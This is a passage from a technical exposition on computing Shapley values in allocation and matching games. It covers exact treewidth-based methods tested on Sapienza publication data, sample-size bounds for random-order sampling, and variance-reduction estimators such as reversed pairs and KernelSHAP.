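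With higher treewidth, each bag contains several agents and goods, and the table needs a row for every relevant combination of their conditions. One coalition may allow many suitable assignments but must count only once, so each row has to describe all the ways of serving the coalition's members so far, not just one. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the treewidth, and the number of sets of combinations can grow doubly exponentially.

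Greco and colleagues asked whether the running time could be a function of the treewidth multiplied by a *fixed* power of the input size. With the table method it can, because the number of rows depends only on the treewidth, each row has one column per coalition size, and combining two rows takes at most about n² multiplications. The method may still be slow, since the number of rows may be enormous.

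### The Sapienza component, solved exactly

Greco and colleagues tested their method on the 685 researchers of Sapienza University who remained after the simplifications, with their 1,352 publications. Lupia and colleagues had estimated a treewidth of 64 for the graph connecting co-authors in this component, and judged it too high for methods of this kind. The graph connecting researchers to publications has a treewidth of 47, which is still very high but falls at the higher value levels.

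| Publications worth at least | Researchers | Connections | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 685 | 5,235 | 47 |
| 0.1 | 685 | 4,665 | 47 |
| 0.4 | 650 | 4,197 | 30 |
| 0.7 | 593 | 3,541 | 18 |
| 1 | 457 | 2,363 | 6 |

The level of 0 adds nothing to anyone's Shapley value, so only the other four matter.

One more simplification made the calculation possible. If only one agent wants some good at a given level, that agent can always be given that good, so the program can delete the agent's connections to all other goods at that level. This may leave another good with only one interested agent, so the program repeats the step. Suppose the four-agent example also had a good worth 4 to agent 3 that nobody else wanted. At level 4, the program would delete agent 3's connection to Y. Only agent 2 would then be connected to Y, so the program would delete agent 2's connection to X, which would break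 up the whole chain.

This simplification is more powerful than deleting goods from the game, because it only has to be valid at one level. Agent 2 may still need X at level 6.

After simplifying every level, Greco and colleagues passed the formula to Sequoia, a general-purpose program for monadic second-order logic. Sequoia computed exact Shapley values for all 685 researchers in about 19 minutes on a desktop processor. This averages half a second for each of the roughly 2,400 researcher-level pairs across the four levels.

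This run allowed only one publication per researcher, so its results are not the researchers' shares of Sapienza's actual score. The earlier approximation is also closer in running time than it looks from the 160 hours spent on its lower bounds, because the sampling itself took 11.75 hours, with 24 threads on a server.

The theory could be extended to a limit of two publications per agent. An agent who can hold two goods adds the same value as two clones added one after the other, each contributing the value of at most one good. The level formula then needs the expected number of goods an agent adds at each level, instead of the probability that it adds one. The clones at most double the size of each bag, but computation grows so fast with treewidth that even this may make it impractical. Greco and colleagues left this case for future work.

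In tests on smaller pieces of the Sapienza graph, with treewidths from 1 to 3, the running time grew slowly with the number of researchers and more sharply with treewidth. In artificial "ladder" games with up to 50 agents, where each agent wants up to three consecutive goods, it grew roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

### Tables designed for one game

A general-purpose logic program has to work out the rows of its tables from a formula, which can be slow. *Efficiently Computing the Shapley Value of Connectivity Games in Low-Treewidth Graphs* instead uses hand-designed tables for games in which a coalition has value only if its members are connected. Each row records which members of the bag are present and which of them are already linked to one another. The paper's program computed exact Shapley values for the network of 69 people with treewidth 8 in a couple of seconds, and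 handled some networks with up to a thousand nodes.

For comparison, the same paper cites a run of the logic-based method for matching games that took nearly nine minutes on a graph with 30 nodes and treewidth 3. Part of the gap comes from the games themselves. The tables for matching must store more information, because a coalition can have many possible matchings, whereas its members alone determine whether it is connected. Hand-designed tables for allocation games would probably still be faster than a general logic program.

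### Matching games

Several of these methods carry over to matching games.

Types make exact computation easier when players fall into a few groups and can pair with anyone outside their own group but nobody inside it. Aziz and de Keijzer show that the Shapley value can then be computed in polynomial time for any fixed number of groups. Connections can differ in value, as long as all those between the same two groups have the same value.

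If n players form a single row, each can pair only with a neighbour, and every pair is worth 1, then a new player adds either 0 or 1. The player adds 0 if the unbroken runs of present players directly to the left and right both have even length, counting an empty run as even, and 1 otherwise. Aziz and de Keijzer use this rule to compute each player's Shapley value in about n⁴ steps. If the players form a closed ring instead, they all have the same value by symmetry.

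For graphs of low treewidth with equal connections, *The Tractability of the Shapley Value over Bounded Treewidth Matching Games* uses a different logical condition. A new player adds nothing exactly when some matching leaves the player out and no chain of re-pairings starting with the player reaches another unpaired player. In the example with three tennis players, the first two are already paired when the third arrives. Pairing the third with one of them leaves the other alone, so the third player adds nothing. Greco and colleagues tested this method on artificial graphs with up to 100 players, where trying all 2¹⁰⁰ coalitions would be infeasible.

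Convexity can also make exact computation efficient. Benedek and colleagues report that Kumabe and Maehara's method for convex matching games runs in almost linear time in the size of the graph. For games in which teams can have more than two members, Kumabe and Maehara also found polynomial-time methods to recognise whether a game is convex and, if it is, to compute its Shapley value. Allocation games have decreasing marginals, so they are convex only in the trivial case where no agent's arrival ever reduces what another agent adds. The single-agent test would already have removed every agent from such a game.

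## Sampling random orders: procedure, cost and number of samples

When a group of agents is too large and interconnected for the exact methods, one can estimate its Shapley values by sampling orders of arrival at random. An agent's average contribution over a few thousand random orders is usually close to its Shapley value. For allocation games, one can calculate in advance how many orders are needed to keep the error within a given bound.

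### The procedure

1. Shuffle the agents so that every order is equally likely.
2. Start with the empty coalition and add the agents one at a time in that order.
3. After each arrival, record how much the coalition's worth has risen.
4. Repeat with new orders, then average the contributions recorded for each agent.

Four random orders of the four-agent example could give these contributions:

| Order | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Total |
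|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| 3, 1, 4, 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 4, 2, 3, 1 | 0 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| 1, 3, 2, 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 12 |
| Average | 4 | 3.5 | 3 | 1.5 | 12 |
| Shapley value | 3.83 | 3.83 | 2.83 | 1.5 | 12 |

The averages add up to 12 no matter how few orders the program draws, so efficiency always holds. Symmetry holds only approximately. After four orders, the estimates for agents 1 and 2 differ by 0.5, although the two agents are interchangeable.

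Irwin Mann and Lloyd Shapley introduced the sampling method in 1960 in RAND's *Values of Large Games, IV*, which treats the US Electoral College as a game. Shapley (1961), in *Values of Large Games, V*, used it on an imaginary horse market with 18 traders, a game a computer can now solve exactly in minutes. Mann and Shapley (1962), in *Values of Large Games, VI*, found a way to compute the values of the 51-player Electoral College game exactly, and the results confirmed the earlier conclusion that the system favours the larger states. Castro, Gómez and Tejada developed the method for general cooperative games in *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009).

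A program can also draw a separate set of random coalitions for each agent and average what the agent adds to them. If all coalitions are equally likely, the average approaches the Banzhaf value, which is 17/4 for agent 1, while the Shapley value is 23/6. To approximate the Shapley value, the program has to first draw a size from 0 to n − 1, each equally likely, and then draw a random coalition of that size. Lupia and colleagues used separate coalitions in their faster program but describe them only as uniformly distributed, so this step is worth checking when rewriting that program.

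### Updating the assignment instead of solving it again

To find what each newcomer adds, Lupia and colleagues solved at most one matching problem per arrival, since they already knew the group's worth before the arrival. When none of the newcomer's neighbours had arrived yet, they skipped the matching and used what the newcomer is worth alone. In games with 15 to 40 agents, this avoided between 18% and 30% of the matchings.

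With common values and one good per agent, the program never has to solve a matching from scratch. It keeps the current best assignment and searches for a good that the newcomer can free up:

1. Mark every good that the newcomer wants.
2. If another agent holds a marked good, mark the other goods that this agent wants, since it could move to one of them.
3. Continue until there is nothing new to mark.
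4. Pick the most valuable marked good that nobody holds, and move each agent along the chain that leads to it. The newcomer adds the value of that good. If every marked good has a holder, the newcomer adds 0 and the assignment stays as it is.

Suppose the agents in the example arrive in the order 2, 3, 1, 4. Agent 2 takes X and agent 3 takes Y. Agent 1 wants only X, so agent 2 moves to Y and agent 3 moves to Z, which is free. Agent 1 therefore adds 2, the value of Z. Agent 4 wants Z, which agent 3 now holds. Agent 3 could go back to Y and agent 2 to X, but agent 1 has no other good to move to, so agent 4 adds 0.

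The search gives the right answer because, when an agent arrives, some best assignment differs from the previous one only along one trail that starts at the newcomer, as in the proof of decreasing marginals. Goods in the middle of the trail pass from one agent to another, which doesn't change the total value when values are common, so the only gain is the value of the good at the end of the trail.

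Each search examines every connection between agents and goods at most once. The largest component of the Sapienza graph has 685 researchers and 5,235 connections, so processing a whole order takes at most 3.6 million checks. Solving the matching for the last arrival from scratch would take on the order of 685³, or about 320 million, steps.

The program runs two searches for an agent who can hold two goods, and the agent's marginal contribution is the sum of the gains from both. The program can also stop processing an order once the coalition's worth reaches that of the whole group, because later agents cannot add anything.

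The search is harder when agents value the same good differently, because passing a good along the trail can change its value. The trail may also end at an agent who gives up a good and gets none in return. For example, if agent 2 values X at 9 and arrives after agents 1 and 3, the best plan takes X from agent 1, who values it at 6, so agent 2 adds 9 − 6 = 3. One step of the Hungarian algorithm finds the best trail in about n² operations.

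In matching games where all connections have equal weight, the program searches for a chain of re-pairings from the newcomer to another unpaired player. By Berge's lemma, which Aziz and de Keijzer state in their appendix, the newcomer adds 1 if such a chain exists and 0 otherwise. A simple search can give the wrong answer when there are cycles with an odd number of players, so the program needs Edmonds' blossom algorithm.

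If we update the assignment as each agent joins, a shared order of n agents takes n searches and gives one sample for every agent. A separate coalition takes about n/2 searches to build and gives one sample for one agent, so in a group of 685 each sample takes about 340 times as many searches.

### How many orders for a fixed error

The number of orders depends on how much an agent's contribution can vary. Its *range* r is the difference between the largest and smallest amounts it can add. In an allocation game, that is its worth alone minus what it adds to all the others. *Hoeffding's inequality* is a general result about averages of independent samples. It limits the chance that the average of m samples misses the true value by ε or more to

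$$2\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2/r^2}.$$

Setting this equal to an acceptable failure chance δ and solving for m gives the sample size that Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, propose:

$$m \;\ge\; \frac{r^2 \ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

Suppose we want all four values in the example to within 0.1, with a chance of at most 1% that any of them misses. Giving each agent a quarter of the failure chance is enough, because the chance that at least one estimate fails is at most the sum of the four separate chances. Agent 1 has a range of 6, so

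$$m \;\ge\; \frac{36 \times \ln(800)}{2 \times 0.01} \approx 12{,}032.3,$$

which means 12,033 orders. Agent 2 needs the same number, agent 3 needs 5,348 and agent 4 needs 1,337. Maleki and colleagues point out that the same orders can serve every agent, so 12,033 orders are enough for all four.

Halving the error quadruples the number of orders, whereas making the failure chance ten times smaller adds only about 4,100 orders for agent 1. Guaranteeing all four values at once takes 26% more orders than guaranteeing agent 1's value alone.

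If the variance σ² of an agent's contributions is known, *Chebyshev's inequality* gives a different sample size, σ²/(δε²). In the example, agent 1 adds 6 in half of all orders, 4 in a sixth, 2 in a twelfth and 0 in a quarter, so the variance is 227/36, or about 6.3. With the same error and failure chance as before, Chebyshev's inequality requires 252,223 orders, 21 times as many as Hoeffding's, because its sample size grows with 1/δ instead of with the logarithm of 1/δ. Maleki (2015), in *Addressing The Computational Issues of the Shapley Value*, compared the two inequalities when only the range is known and found that Hoeffding's needs fewer samples whenever the failure chance is below about 23%.

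Castro, Gómez and Tejada relied on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many samples approximately follows a bell curve. By this approximation, about 5,800 orders are enough for agent 1, fewer than half of Hoeffding's number. Maleki and colleagues object that the theorem is exact only in the limit of infinitely many samples and leaves an unknown error for any finite number. The Berry–Esseen theorem does bound that error, but for agent 1 and 5,800 orders the bound is about 0.8 percentage points, more than the 0.25% failure chance we are trying to guarantee. The bell curve is probably a good guide to the typical error here, but it does not prove that the failure chance is that small.

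### Error as a percentage of the value

An error of 0.1 is under 3% of agent 1's Shapley value but almost 7% of agent 4's. When Shapley values are used to divide money, people usually want the same percentage guarantee for every agent. In allocation games, we can give such a guarantee knowing nothing about the agents except their number.

Let b be the worth of agent i alone, X its contribution in a random order, and φ its Shapley value, which is the mean of X.

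1. X is never negative and never more than b, because marginals are decreasing.
2. The agent arrives first in 1/n of all orders and then adds b, so φ is at least b/n.
3. Since X is at most b, X² is at most bX. The mean of X² is therefore at most bφ, and by step 2 this is at most nφ².
4. The variance is the mean of X² minus φ², so it is at most (n − 1)φ².

By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average of m orders misses φ by a fraction ε of φ or more is at most (n − 1)/(mε²). Adding up the chances for n agents and setting the sum equal to δ gives

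$$m = \frac{n(n-1)}{\delta\,\varepsilon^2}.$$

A *Chernoff bound* is a sharper inequality for sums of independent amounts between 0 and 1. Here the amounts are X/b, whose mean is at least 1/n. For ε up to 1, the chance that one agent's estimate misses by a fraction ε or more is at most

$$2\,e^{-\varepsilon^2 m/(3n)},$$

so that for all n agents together

$$m = \frac{3n\,\ln(2n/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

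orders are enough. For the 685 researchers in the large Sapienza component, with an error of 5% and a failure chance of 1%, the Chebyshev formula gives about 1.9 × 10¹⁰ orders and the Chernoff formula about 9.7 × 10⁶. These two figures are a direct calculation from the formulas and not results that Lupia and colleagues published. Both formulas guarantee the same thing for the same procedure, yet one asks for about 1,900 times as many orders.

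A known lower bound on φ can further reduce the number of samples. If φ is at least ℓ, an error of εℓ is at most εφ, so Hoeffding's formula applies with εℓ in place of ε. Lupia and colleagues used their lower bounds this way.

| Guarantee | What one needs to know | Orders | In the four-agent example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed error, Hoeffding | Range r | r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²) | 12,033 |
| Fixed error, Chebyshev | Variance σ² | nσ² / (δε²) | 252,223 |
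| Percentage error, Chebyshev | Decreasing marginals | n(n − 1) / (δε²) | 480,000 |
| Percentage error, Chernoff | Decreasing marginals | 3n ln(2n/δ) / ε² | 32,087 |
| Percentage error, Hoeffding | Range r and lower bound ℓ | r² ln(2n/δ) / (2ε²ℓ²) | 5,348 |

The last column uses a failure chance of 1% for all four agents together, with an error of 0.1 in the first two rows and 5% in the other three. Where a row depends on the agent, the column gives the value for the agent who needs the most orders. The last row uses the sharper lower bounds from the neighbours, before any tightening by symmetry.

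Hoeffding's formula with a lower bound ℓ suits agents whose ℓ is not much smaller than their range r. Its sample size grows with the square of r/ℓ, whereas that of a Chernoff bound using the same ℓ grows linearly with b/ℓ. If r is close to the agent's worth alone, Hoeffding's formula needs fewer orders than the Chernoff bound when r/ℓ is below about 6.

A small percentage error in the Shapley value can be a large error in what someone pays. In the four-agent example, agent 2 receives Y and pays 1/6. A 5% error in agent 2's value is 0.19, which is enough to make agent 2 receive money instead of paying. When Ana and Ben share their flat, Ben's value is 550 and his surplus after rent is 50, so a 5% error in his value is more than half of his surplus. If the payments matter most, it is safer to set the allowed error as a fixed amount of money and use the first formula.

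### The proof for increasing marginals

This procedure is an FPRAS because it guarantees a percentage error, the number of orders grows polynomially with n and 1/ε, and each order takes polynomial time. Liben-Nowell, Sharp and colleagues proved the original result in *Computing Shapley Value in Supermodular Coalitional Games* for games in which an agent never adds less to a larger coalition and no coalition loses worth by growing. In allocation games, an agent never adds more to a larger coalition.

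The result carries over through the *dual game*, in which a coalition is worth what the whole group would lose if the coalition left:

$$v^*(C) = v(N) - v(N \setminus C).$$

In the dual game, an agent adds to a coalition C what it adds in the original game to all the other agents outside C. Reversing an order therefore gives each agent the same contribution in the dual game as it had in the original. In the four-agent example, the order 2, 1, 4, 3 gives contributions of 6, 4, 2 and 0 in the original game, and the order 3, 4, 1, 2 gives 0, 2, 4 and 6 in the dual game. The two games have the same Shapley values, and decreasing marginals in one become increasing marginals in the other. Greco and Scarcello used the dual game to apply the FPRAS to allocation games. The program never has to construct the dual game, because reversing a random order gives another random order.

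Liben-Nowell and colleagues use 4n(n − 1)/ε² orders, which gives a failure chance of 1/4. To reduce this chance, they repeat the run several times and take the median of each agent's estimates. For 685 agents and an error of 5%, three runs bring the failure chance below 1%, with about 2.2 billion orders in total. That is fewer than Chebyshev's formula requires for a single run but about 230 times the Chernoff number. The medians also no longer add up to the worth of the whole group, so the estimates need rescaling, which a plain average over one long run avoids.

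In their proof, Liben-Nowell and colleagues bound the variance of an agent's contribution by comparing it with a variable that equals nφ with probability 1/n and 0 otherwise, which they state has at least as large a variance. Maleki objected that a variable with a given minimum and maximum has the largest variance when it takes each with probability 1/2. Liben-Nowell and colleagues have since acknowledged in a note added to their paper that a step in their proof was wrong, and they refer readers to Maleki's thesis.

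The disputed inequality is nevertheless true. The variable that takes each extreme half the time has a mean halfway between them, but the two variables in the proof both have mean φ. By the argument in step 3 above, a variable between 0 and some maximum with a given mean has the largest variance when it takes only the values 0 and the maximum. The theorem therefore holds with its original number of orders.

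The bound can be far above the actual variance, though. Agent 1's contributions have a variance of 6.3, but the bound is 8.3 when computed from the agent's stand-alone worth and Shapley value, and 44.1 when computed from only the number of agents.

Maleki also criticised the sample size for growing with the number of agents and proposed formulas that depend only on the range. The comparison is not quite fair, because those formulas guarantee an absolute error, while the criticised sample size guarantees a percentage error. Converting an absolute error into a percentage requires a lower bound on the value, and if the only one available is b/n, the sample size again depends on the number of agents.

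### Matching games

The argument changes in a matching game, because a player who arrives first has nobody to pair with and adds 0. Aziz and de Keijzer instead use player i's most valuable connection, worth w, to some player j. Player i can't add more than w, since removing i and its connection from a matching leaves a valid matching of the others. If j arrives first and i second, i adds w. This happens in a fraction 1/(n(n − 1)) of all orders, so i's Shapley value is at least w/(n(n − 1)).

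The Shapley value can be this small, as in the market with one seller and two buyers, where each buyer's value is 5/3 = 10/(3 × 2).

From this lower bound, Aziz and de Keijzer derive a sample of 4n²(n − 1)²/ε² orders for one player, with a failure chance of 1/4. They bound the mean of X² by w². The tighter bound wφ, which step 3 above uses for allocation games, is also valid here and reduces the sample to 4n(n − 1)/ε² orders. With 100 players and an error of 10%, this lowers the number of orders from 39 billion to about 4 million. Their program also first checks whether the player has any connection of positive value. If not, the Shapley value is exactly 0 and no sampling is needed.

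The number of samples needed for a fixed error depends on the range of an agent's contributions, and the formula for this range in Maleki's thesis can give too small a value. It takes the difference between what an agent adds when last and when first, and the thesis states it for every game in which two separate coalitions never lose by merging. The example with three tennis players, any two of whom can win 1 together, is such a game. Each player adds 0 when first and 0 when last, so the formula gives a range of 0 and therefore no samples, although a player who arrives second adds 1. In a matching game, the value of the player's best connection is a safe choice for the range.

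### Games without any percentage guarantee

Allocation and matching games have an FPRAS because an agent's largest contribution occurs in a reasonable share of the orders. In an arbitrary game, the only orders that determine an agent's Shapley value may be too rare to find. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove this with a game in which the algorithm can only query the worth of coalitions.

Suppose there are 40 agents, including agent i. A coalition is worth 1 if it has more than 20 members, or if it has exactly 20 and i is not among them. All other coalitions are worth 0. Agent i adds nothing to any coalition, so its Shapley value is 0. If the worth of one 20-agent coalition without i is changed from 1 to 0, agent i adds 1 to that coalition, and agent i's Shapley value rises to about 1 in 2.8 trillion.

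An estimate with a percentage guarantee must be 0 in the original game and positive in the altered one. To tell the two games apart, the program must find the one altered coalition among 69 billion candidates. The number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of agents, so no program that computes only polynomially many worths can reliably find the altered one, even with random sampling.

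Liben-Nowell and colleagues also show that increasing marginals alone are not enough for a percentage guarantee. If worth can fall when a coalition grows, an agent's positive and negative contributions can cancel to exactly 0, and a tiny change in one coalition's worth then makes the Shapley value non-zero. The same can happen in an allocation game when each agent pays a cost to take part. Sampling the game without the costs and subtracting them afterwards is better, although the percentage guarantee then applies to the value before costs.

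Sampling can still estimate the Shapley value to within a fixed additive error in all these games if one knows the range of the agent's marginal contributions. In the game with 40 agents, it would correctly place agent i's value within 0.01 of 0.

Even where the percentage guarantee holds, each extra decimal digit of accuracy requires 100 times as many orders. Liben-Nowell and colleagues prove that no method's work can grow only in proportion to the number of digits if the method can learn about a game only by querying the worths of coalitions. Their proof does not cover allocation games, where a method can also see the agents' values for the goods, but #P-hardness leads to the same conclusion. If the goods have whole-number values, every Shapley value in a game with n agents is a fraction with denominator n!, so a sufficiently accurate estimate can be rounded to the exact value. For 100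 agents this takes around 160 digits. A method that needed only modest work per digit would therefore solve a #P-hard problem in polynomial time, which is believed to be impossible.

### The Sapienza runs

Lupia and colleagues tested two sampling programs on the Sapienza data, both with a failure chance of 1%. One is the FPRAS with shared orders, which takes the Chebyshev number of samples, n(n − 1)/(δε²). The other draws separate coalitions for each researcher and sets the number of samples by Hoeffding's formula with the lower bounds. Both split the work among 24 threads, which need little communication because the samples are independent.

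For small games they compared the estimates with exact values. The allowed error was 30%, and the table shows the errors that occurred.

| Researchers | Orders in the FPRAS | Largest error, FPRAS | Average error, FPRAS | Largest error, Hoeffding | Average error, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 233,000 | 1% | 0.3% | 9.3% | 4.6% |
| 23 | 562,000 | 0.15% | 0.017% | 9.8% | 1.1% |
| 26 | 722,000 | 0.011% | 0.002% | 9.7% | 1.9% |

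The numbers of orders follow from the formula and agree with the numbers of matchings that Lupia and colleagues report, such as 3.5 million for 15 researchers. Their algorithm, as printed, increases the counter after every agent instead of after every order, so a program that copied it would stop after m/n orders.

The FPRAS was more accurate only because it drew far more samples than it needed. With 15 researchers, Hoeffding's formula gives a sample size of just 45 for a researcher whose range equals the lower bound, compared with 233,000 orders for the FPRAS. Errors of up to 10% are about what one would expect from so few samples, and they are well within the formula's 30% error bound.

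For the component with 685 researchers and an allowed error of 5%, the Hoeffding program took 11.75 hours, not including the 160 hours spent on the lower bounds. Lupia and colleagues estimated that the FPRAS would have taken 3.33 years and did not run it.

Most of the 3.33 years comes from using Chebyshev's inequality to set the number of orders. If the time is proportional to the number of orders, the same program would have finished in about 15 hours with the number given by the Chernoff bound, with the same guarantee and without any lower bounds. Updating the assignment would also reduce the time per order. With two publications per researcher, an order takes at most about 7 million checks. At 100 million checks per second on each of the 24 threads, all 9.7 million orders would take at most 8 hours.

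Lupia and colleagues also ran the Hoeffding program with a fixed error on the original component of 1,176 researchers. With an error of 5, on a scale where a top publication appears to count as 100, the program took about 20.5 hours. With the same error, it took 5.6 hours on the simplified component of 685 researchers. They estimated that an error of 1 would take about 31 days on the original component.

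## Estimators that need fewer samples

The number of random orders needed for a given accuracy is proportional to the variance of an agent's contributions, which is about 6.31 for agent 1 in the four-agent example. Some estimators need fewer samples because they choose samples whose errors partly cancel. Others compute part of the Shapley value exactly and sample only the rest.

Most published tests of these estimators use games from machine learning. When researchers explain a model's prediction, the players are the model's inputs, called *features*, and a coalition's worth is what the model predicts from those features alone. In data valuation, the players are pieces of training data. In both cases, finding a worth means running or retraining a model, so researchers compare estimators by the number of worths they use. In an allocation game, finding a worth takes only one search if the program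 already has the best assignment for the same coalition with one agent fewer, so different estimators are useful there.

### Sampling each coalition size separately

Much of the variance comes from agent 1's position in the order, since it adds 6 when it arrives first and 0 when it arrives last. *Stratified sampling* removes this part by drawing equally many coalitions of each size and averaging the results. The variance of agent 1's contribution to coalitions of size 0, 1, 2 and 3 is 0, 8/9, 8/3 and 0. The variance per sample is the average of these, 8/9 or about 0.89, which is about a seventh of the original.

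Sizes 0 and 3 contain only one coalition each, so one sample per size is enough. *Neyman allocation* gives each size a number of samples proportional to its standard deviation, here 37% for size 1 and 63% for size 2. This reduces the variance per sample to 0.41. The standard deviations are usually unknown in advance, but *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) describes adaptive schemes that estimate them during sampling.

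Maleki and colleagues proposed stratifying by coalition size in 2013, and Castro and colleagues improved the allocation of samples in 2017. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues tested the 2017 version in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* (2021). It needs at least two samples for every combination of player and position, or at least 2n² in total for n players, and they could not run it on their two largest games, which had 90 and 107 players.

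For the 685 researchers in the large Sapienza component, the minimum is 938,450 coalitions. Each takes about 343 searches to build, so the total work is about the same as for 470,000 shared orders.

Coalition size is also a poor variable to stratify by when most earlier arrivals don't affect an agent's marginal contribution. If two of 100 agents want the same good, worth 6, and nobody else does, either agent's marginal contribution has variance 9. Stratifying by size only lowers this to 5.9. Stratifying by how many *neighbours* (agents who want some of the same goods) came earlier works better. An agent with d neighbours has d + 1 equally likely cases, and in this example the variance within both cases is zero.

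### Adding the reverse of each order

Another method uses each random order twice, forwards and backwards, so the agents who come before agent 1 in one pass come after it in the other.

| Agents before agent 1 in one order | In the other | Agent 1 adds | Average | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2, 3, 4 | 6 and 0 | 3 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | 4 and 6 | 5 | 1/6 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | 6 and 4 | 5 | 1/6 |
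| 4 | 2, 3 | 6 and 2 | 4 | 1/6 |

The average over an order and its reverse has a variance of 29/36, or about 0.81, compared with 3.15 for the average over two independent orders. Both take the same amount of work, so independent sampling would need about four times as many orders to reach the same variance.

In allocation games, reversal never increases the variance. The proof uses decreasing marginals.

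1. Give each agent an independent random arrival time between 0 and 1. Reversing the order means replacing every time t with 1 − t.
2. If agent i arrives later, more agents come before it, so it can't add more. If another agent arrives later, i can't add less. Agent i's contribution X therefore moves in a fixed direction with each arrival time, and its contribution X′ in the reversed order moves in the opposite direction.
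3. Change one arrival time and keep the others fixed. The changes in X and X′ never have the same sign, so their product is never positive. On average, that product is twice the covariance of X and X′, which therefore can't be positive.
4. Averaging over one arrival time leaves the directions for the other times unchanged, so the argument can be repeated for each time in turn.

The same reasoning applies to the exponentials of X and X′, which the Hoeffding and Chernoff bounds use. All the sample-size formulas for allocation games therefore stay valid if half of the orders are reversals of the other half.

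The proof fails for matching games. In the example with three tennis players, a player adds 1 when arriving second and 0 otherwise. Reversing the order keeps the second player second, so both orders give the same result, and their average has twice the variance of an average over two independent orders.

Averaging each player's marginal contributions over an order and its reverse gives the exact Shapley value if the worth of every coalition is a sum of amounts for its single players and pairs of players. Each pair's amount goes to one player in the first order and to the other in the reverse, so each gets half on average. One order and its reverse are therefore enough for any induced subgraph game. *Shapley Values* (2025), a paper on paired sampling, proves this exactness result for paired orders and for a paired version of regression.

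In one allocation game, agent 1's marginal contribution is 6, minus 2 if agent 2 came earlier in the order, minus 2 more if agents 2 and 3 both did, and minus 2 more if agents 2, 3 and 4 all did. Averaging over an order and its reverse removes the randomness from the first deduction, because agent 2 comes before agent 1 in exactly one of them. The other two deductions remain random.

In tests by Mitchell and colleagues, reversed pairs beat the other existing methods on all six data sets. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports that they often more than doubled the speed of convergence on well-conditioned data, where no feature is nearly a combination of the others, but helped little on other data.

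*Estimation of the Shapley value by ergodic sampling* (Illés and Kerényi, 2019) estimates Shapley values in cooperative games rather than machine-learning models. Its algorithm pairs each order of the players with a rearrangement of it, chosen to make a player's marginal contributions in the two orders negatively correlated. The variance was no higher than with independent samples in seven of eight games, and the estimates improved by almost 60% on average in five. A similar method may suit matching games, where pairing each order with its reverse can increase the variance.

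### Orders that are far apart

Reversal puts two orders as far apart as possible. Mitchell and colleagues extended the idea to larger sets of orders. They measure how different two orders are by counting the pairs of players that the orders rank in opposite ways, and they tested four ways of spreading orders out:

- *Kernel herding* repeatedly draws some random candidates and keeps the one least similar to the orders already chosen.
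- *Sequential Bayesian quadrature* also chooses orders one at a time, but gives them unequal weights in the average.
- *Orthogonal* sampling represents orders as points on a sphere, where an order and its reverse lie on opposite sides. It draws n − 1 random directions at right angles to one another and takes the orders nearest to these directions and their opposites, 2(n − 1) in total.
- *Sobol* sampling maps a standard sequence of evenly spread points onto the same sphere.

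The first two methods did well with 8 and 10 players but did worse than reversed pairs with 90 and 107. Sobol sampling did worse than reversed pairs on four of the six data sets. Orthogonal sampling did about as well as reversed pairs with few samples, and better on all six data sets as the number of samples grew.

Choosing the orders also takes time. Kernel herding needed 242 seconds to choose 1,000 orders of 200 players, while orthogonal and Sobol sampling took at most about 2 seconds. The difference matters little if computing each worth requires running a neural network. But processing an order in the Sapienza component takes only a few hundredths of a second, so herding would take longer than the matching. Orthogonal sampling takes time roughly proportional to n² for each order, which is manageable, but one set for 685 agents contains 1,368 orders.

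A simple rule for spreading orders can increase the variance. The rule takes a random order and repeatedly moves the first agent to the end, so that each agent occupies every position once. In the four-agent example, averaging the four resulting orders gives a variance of 0.31, compared with 1.58 for four independent orders. But for the two rivals among 100 agents, averaging the 100 resulting orders gives a variance of 2.9, compared with 0.09 for independent orders, because the rotated orders all come from a single random arrangement and share its errors. Reversal gives both rivals exactly 3.

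### Fitting an additive game

*KernelSHAP*, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain predictions, treats the Shapley values as the solution of a regression problem. It looks for one number per agent such that the numbers of a coalition's members add up as closely as possible to the coalition's worth. The Shapley values are the numbers x that minimise

$$\sum_{C} \frac{1}{\binom{n}{c}\,c\,(n-c)} \Big(\sum_{i \in C} x_i - v(C)\Big)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N),$$

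where C runs over all coalitions except the empty one and the whole group, and c is the size of C. KernelSHAP samples some of the coalitions and solves the smaller problem, so each worth helps to estimate every agent's value.

An additive game fits an allocation game poorly. By Moulin's stand-alone test, the Shapley values of a coalition's members never sum to more than its worth, so the errors all have the same sign. *Paired sampling* mostly corrects this by always sampling a coalition C together with its complement. The regression then fits the average of v(C) and the worth the full group would lose if C left.

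| Coalition | Worth | Group's loss if it left | Average | Sum of Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3.83 |
| {1,2} | 10 | 6 | 8 | 7.67 |
| {1,3} | 10 | 4 | 7 | 6.67 |
| {1,4} | 8 | 2 | 5 | 5.33 |
| {1,2,3} | 12 | 10 | 11 | 10.5 |

Over all coalitions, the weighted sum of squared errors falls from 6.08 to 0.42.

Averaging also removes every interaction between two agents. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression, which improves the estimates if there are enough samples. It proves that with paired sampling, plain KernelSHAP gives the same estimates as a regression that includes terms for pairs of agents.

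Musco and Witter (2024), in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, sample coalitions in proportion to their leverage scores, whereas KernelSHAP favours very small and very large coalitions. A *leverage score* measures how much one row of a regression problem can influence the solution. Here each row corresponds to a coalition, and Musco and Witter proved that its score is one divided by the number of coalitions of its size, so this sampling makes every size equally likely. Computing a number of worths that grows only slightly faster than n is then enough to fit the regression almost as well as the true Shapley values do.

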